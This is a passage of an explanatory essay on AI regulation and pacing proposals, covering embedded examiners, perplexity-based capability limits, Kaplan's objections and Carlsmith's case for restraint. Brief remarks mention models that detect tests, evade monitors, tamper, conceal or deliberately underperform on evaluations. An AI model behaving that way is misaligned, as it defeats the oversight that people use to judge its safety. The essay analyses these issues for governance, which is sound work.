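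Federal examiners would work inside the companies that build the most advanced models, as they do in large banks and nuclear power plants. They would have full access to models and facilities during development, and would check that the safeguards matched each model's level. They would deal only with national security and stay out of content moderation and business decisions. OpenAI's embedded assessors have a similar role, but OpenAI invited them and could choose not to again.

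A common scale would address the complaint about careless rivals, at least among American companies, because a model's requirements would no longer depend on what competitors did. It would also let outsiders compare different companies' models. But under the proposal, the agencies would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable at each level, which is the hardest part.

The nuclear comparison also has limits. A nuclear facility's category depends largely on how much radioactive material it holds, which inspectors can measure. Examiners would have to infer a model's level from tests that the model might detect, and the right level could change if someone connected it to new tools. The scale would also need frequent revision. OpenAI released one flagship model, shelved a second and released a third in less than eleven weeks, well under half the time the agencies would be given to write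 the scale's first version.

The proposal does not specify whether an examiner could stop a release. Its explicit penalties, including civil liability for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks or recklessly ignore warning signs, appear in a part about military and intelligence uses. Bank regulators can order a bank to change its practices, but if AI examiners could only report their findings, a company with a model like GPT-6.1 Astra would still decide for itself whether to launch it.

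## Proposals to slow capabilities until safeguards catch up

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work has time to catch up. It applies to the whole sequence of models, unlike release standards and hazard levels, which apply to particular models. It affects the assurance gap mainly by slowing the growth in required assurance, because more capable models can do more harm and so require more.

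Suppose a developer has a gap of two powers of ten, so its evidence supports a failure rate 100 times higher than the stakes allow. Each year, growing capabilities raise the required level by one power of ten, while safety work raises the achieved level by half a power. After two years the gap is three. If the developer halves its capability growth and the requirement slows in proportion, both levels rise by half a power a year and the gap stays at two. Closing it takes more:

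| Policy | Required level, rise per year | Achieved level, rise per year | Gap after two years | Years to close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | Never |
| Capability growth halved | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | Never |
| Growth halved, safety work 50% faster | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Growth stopped | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Growth stopped, safety work half as fast | 0 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 8 |

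The last row covers the case where safety researchers need new models to study, so a halt would slow their work too. The table leaves out growth in use. If a product is spreading quickly, pacing alone can't hold the gap steady.

### Amodei's case for slowing now

People proposed a pause as early as 2023. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because nobody had a good answer for how to use the extra time. Models in 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents, and weren't capable of significant deception, cheating or hacking. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In the table's terms, the achieved level of assurance would have barely risen each year, however long the pause.

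Current models misbehave in ways researchers can study, and Amodei calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes even one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend the time on alignment.

Amodei is probably right about experiments, since much of what researchers now know about tampering and concealment comes from agents that didn't exist in 2023. But developers could have spent a pause in 2023 protecting model weights, and governments could have spent it training auditors and writing laws, none of which depended on such agents. Amodei himself counts time for public deliberation among the benefits of pacing.

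His reasons for urgency are the attack on Hugging Face and recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build the next generation of AI. He says recursive self-improvement has made progress drastically faster since about the summer of 2026. If the required level in the example rose by one power of ten in the first year and two in the second, the gap would reach four powers of ten instead of three.

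His September essay proposes three steps, which need not happen in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and assess how it trains its models.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult and needs government support.
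- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of verifying that everybody complies.

Anthropic committed to the embedded evaluators without waiting for other companies, and the evaluators have started work. They can check whether a developer keeps a promise to slow down, but they don't slow development themselves. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluators may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. Apollo Research wants developers to state specific safety claims that evaluators can verify or refute.

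In the November essay, Amodei outlines legislation based on five principles. Developers would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and host embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to rule out full recursive self-improvement, and would pace the development of the most advanced models. Only the speed limits and pacing would slow the growth in how much assurance AI systems require, while the other measures would improve the evidence about models.

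Anthropic has also held back the general release of new advanced models and delayed training its latest one. Delaying training slows capabilities more than holding back release, because staff can still use an unreleased model to build its successors.

Amodei hopes other companies will follow, in what he calls a "race to the top". When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. He says after a few such messages, those companies become much more interested in the practice. This may work for practices that are easy to copy, but delaying training could hurt a competitor far more than losing a few recruits.

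### Limits that rise with safeguards

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI's proposal of 30 November, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would change over time, and they want developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They describe human empowerment as a reason both to set these limits and to keep building AI.

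Under such a rule, the required level would rise only as the achieved level caught up, rather than by a fixed amount each year. This is better than a fixed slowdown because nobody has to predict how fast safety research will progress. But if there is already a gap when developers agree on the first limit, they have to stay at that limit until the gap closes. In the example, that would take four years, a much greater sacrifice than the word "evolving" suggests.

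Downes (2026) calls the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in a commentary with the same title, *People must remain in control of the future*. The complaint is reasonable as long as nobody has defined a limit or said which safeguards are sufficient. Eight days earlier, OpenAI had at least suggested a scale on which limits could be set.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

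The scale came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and perplexity measures how well the model then predicts text it hasn't seen. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, then

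log-perplexity = average of −ln p.

Lower scores are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would score 0.69, and its perplexity would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the logarithm the pretraining loss.

OpenAI measures it on a collection of its own internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives the main figures. The third column converts them to a typical probability for the right token, assuming natural logarithms:

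| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | The next generation of chatbots |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative capabilities |

Pachocki argues that prediction is the source of a model's intelligence, and that developers' many other methods mostly put it to use. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that perplexity has also stayed informative while models outgrew many benchmarks. Publishing the figures showed competitors where OpenAI stands, but Pachocki thought shared safety measures justified doing so.

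Pachocki also named four weaknesses: scores are hard to compare between companies, they don't correspond to tests that anyone could act on, they miss progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) discuss these weaknesses in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* and think an outside body could solve the comparison problem fairly easily with a shared set of test data.

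A more serious problem is that a perplexity limit would miss progress made after pretraining. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, general capability rose from 126 to 152 on an index that combines many benchmarks, reported in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The best score on that index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. A perplexity limit set in 2023, a little below GPT-4's score, would probably have allowed most of this progress.

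Since GPT-5.3, pretraining scores have improved quickly again, so a limit would now have more effect. Mowshowitz relays Ord's worry that the shape of OpenAI's graph comes from the company's measurement method. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits it had little unseen text to test on.

### Kaplan's reply

On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with the company's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

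The most important is that it ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's index of general capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Epoch AI's public scores give the same order, with 137 for GPT-4.5 and 147 for o3. Anthropic's own models show the pattern too. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. (Each company measures loss on its own code, so one can compare the slopes of their curves but not the levels.)

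A limit on pretraining might still slow reinforcement learning eventually, if further gains need a better starting model. Larsen and colleagues are unsure whether it would. They find it plausible that reinforcement learning could already turn one of today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could make the score worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme case: a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity. A subtler trick would also work. Suppose a model scores 0.69, the level at which Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. If its developer trained it to give the right token a probability of one in a billion in just 1 per cent of cases, its score would be

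0.99 × 0.69 + 0.01 × 20.7 ≈ 0.89,

close to GPT-4's. Auditors could look for such tricks by reading the training code and data, or by training the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. They would have more trouble with a developer that changed its training method for plausible reasons and got a worse score as a side effect.

Kaplan also expects a limit on pretraining to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026) reports that Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could lower the assurance achieved while holding back only part of the assurance required.

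During a slowdown, companies could also discover better training methods that they aren't yet allowed to use. Larsen and colleagues call such a stock of unused progress an overhang. Suppose developers in the first example halve capability growth for two years, then drop the limit and immediately reach the capabilities they would have had without it. The required level jumps by one power of ten, and the gap becomes three powers of ten, the same as without any pacing. The slowdown has lowered risk for two years but left the world no better prepared for the models that follow.

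Larsen and colleagues still support the proposal. They think obvious cheating would probably be discovered, an overhang is harmful on balance only if the later surge outweighs the time gained, and a working standard could be extended to cover other kinds of progress. They would prefer it to limit new training methods as well. Dean and Larsen offer an alternative, cutting the share of compute that goes to capabilities research, which does more to slow the discovery of new training methods. In their example, that share falls from about two thirds to 20 per cent, and just over half of all compute serves customers. But this also leaves an overhang, because a company could switch the chips back to capabilities research.

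### Measuring potential harm

Any limit meant to hold down the required level of assurance needs a measure of capability that tracks potential harm. Perplexity tracks it only indirectly, since perplexity predicts general ability imperfectly and general ability predicts harm imperfectly. Two models with the same overall score may differ greatly in their skill at hacking or biology. Harm also depends on tools, access and supervision, which a score for the model alone cannot include.

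Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are more directly related to the danger than loss is. For example, when a model is better at evading monitors, a larger share of harmful attempts succeed. But all three are harder to measure than loss. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. A model could also deliberately do badly on a test of evasion.

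Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that planned AI laws in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were largely based on the assumption that progress came from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before answering.

Setting several limits, and stopping at whichever a model reaches first, would catch more of the dangerous models than a perplexity limit alone. With a loss limit of 0.89 and a capability limit of 145, both GPT-4.5 and o3 would have had to wait for better safeguards. Some harmless models would have to wait too, which seems acceptable if a developer can win an exemption by showing that a particular model is safe. That again raises the question of what evidence is enough to show safety.

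### Stopping until safety is shown

Some people want development to stop until developers can show that it is safe. Carlsmith's March essay gives the basic argument for restraint, which is that humanity could lose everything if any stage of development leaves too little time to make the next one safe. He thinks people who consider such scenarios realistic but reject significant restraint are in effect planning to die in them.

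Amodei opposes a halt because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because people would lose great benefits. He also believes that companies can build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. This standard lets a developer continue while in doubt about whether safety is possible. Advocates of a halt want a stricter one, under which developers would continue only once convinced that safety had been achieved.

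Carlsmith comes close to their standard for regulation within a country. If a company's work poses a meaningful risk of killing everyone, he thinks it reasonable to require a safety case at least as detailed as those for nuclear power or commercial flight, and to make it illegal to go ahead until a neutral third party certifies that the work meets clear standards. The effect of such a law depends on whether anyone could write that safety case. If the attainable level of assurance is below the required one, the law would amount to a halt of unknown length, which its supporters may accept but should expect.

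### Needing better models for safety research

One argument against slowing down is that safety research needs more capable models, both to study and to do the research. Carlsmith accepts much of this argument. He considers human alignment researchers too scarce and too slow, and hopes that AI systems will take over much of their work. He argues that the most extreme forms of restraint, which would shut down nearly all AI development indefinitely, neglect the research that the extra time is supposed to allow.

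But the argument doesn't show that faster progress is better, because AI systems also need time to do the research. People could also repeat it every year, saying that the next models will be more informative than the current ones. The argument was much stronger in 2023, before researchers had capable agents to study and use. A developer can now use its existing models for safety research while it delays their successors.

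### Losing ground to less careful developers

The most common objection is that careful developers would slow down and careless ones would overtake them. Carlsmith illustrates the problem with two countries racing to build superintelligence. Country A puts the chance of extinction at 50 per cent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if country B does, and only 10 per cent if neither rushes. To compare A's choices, suppose that A values a world it leads at 1, a world B leads at 0.5, a shared world at 0.75 and extinction at 0. If both rush, each is equally likely to win.

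| | B rushes | B goes slowly |
|---|---|---|
| A rushes | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| A goes slowly | 0.20 | 0.68 |

A does better to rush if B rushes and to go slowly if B goes slowly. This makes the race more like a stag hunt, in which cooperation is stable once both sides expect it, than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side gains by cheating whatever the other does. Carlsmith stresses that expectations can therefore be self-fulfilling, because a country that assumes its rival will rush has a reason to rush.

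The result holds under large changes in the invented values. If A values a shared world at the average of a world it leads and a world B leads, it prefers to go slow when B does, as long as it values a world led by B at more than about a ninth of one it leads. The result is much more sensitive to beliefs about risk. A government that thinks extinction very unlikely gains by rushing whatever others do, and may not want an agreement. Evidence about the danger could therefore matter as much to coordination as any treaty.

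A company acting alone can either use up its lead by slowing down until others catch up, or drop out of the race and publish safety research from behind. If safety work narrows the gap by half a power of ten a year, a six-month lead would give it time to close only an eighth of the gap in the example. Dropping out wouldn't remove the risk from those still racing, though Carlsmith notes that the company could then devote more of its resources to safety research that others can use.

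This is why he regards collective restraint as more important, and why he worries about its side effects. Enforcing limits worldwide could concentrate power in a few governments or a single project, and a badly designed agreement could let authoritarian states get ahead. Clumsy restraint could also provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. However, the most advanced AI depends on large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments an unusually good way to control it.

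Carlsmith concludes that countries should try hard to gain the ability to slow AI development, which he calls "building the brakes". He accepts that the downsides of using it may sometimes be too great even when serious risk remains. People who disagree about whether to slow down today could still agree on much of this preparation, since checks on compute and evaluators inside companies take time to set up, and a government that waits for proof of danger may have no way to act on it.
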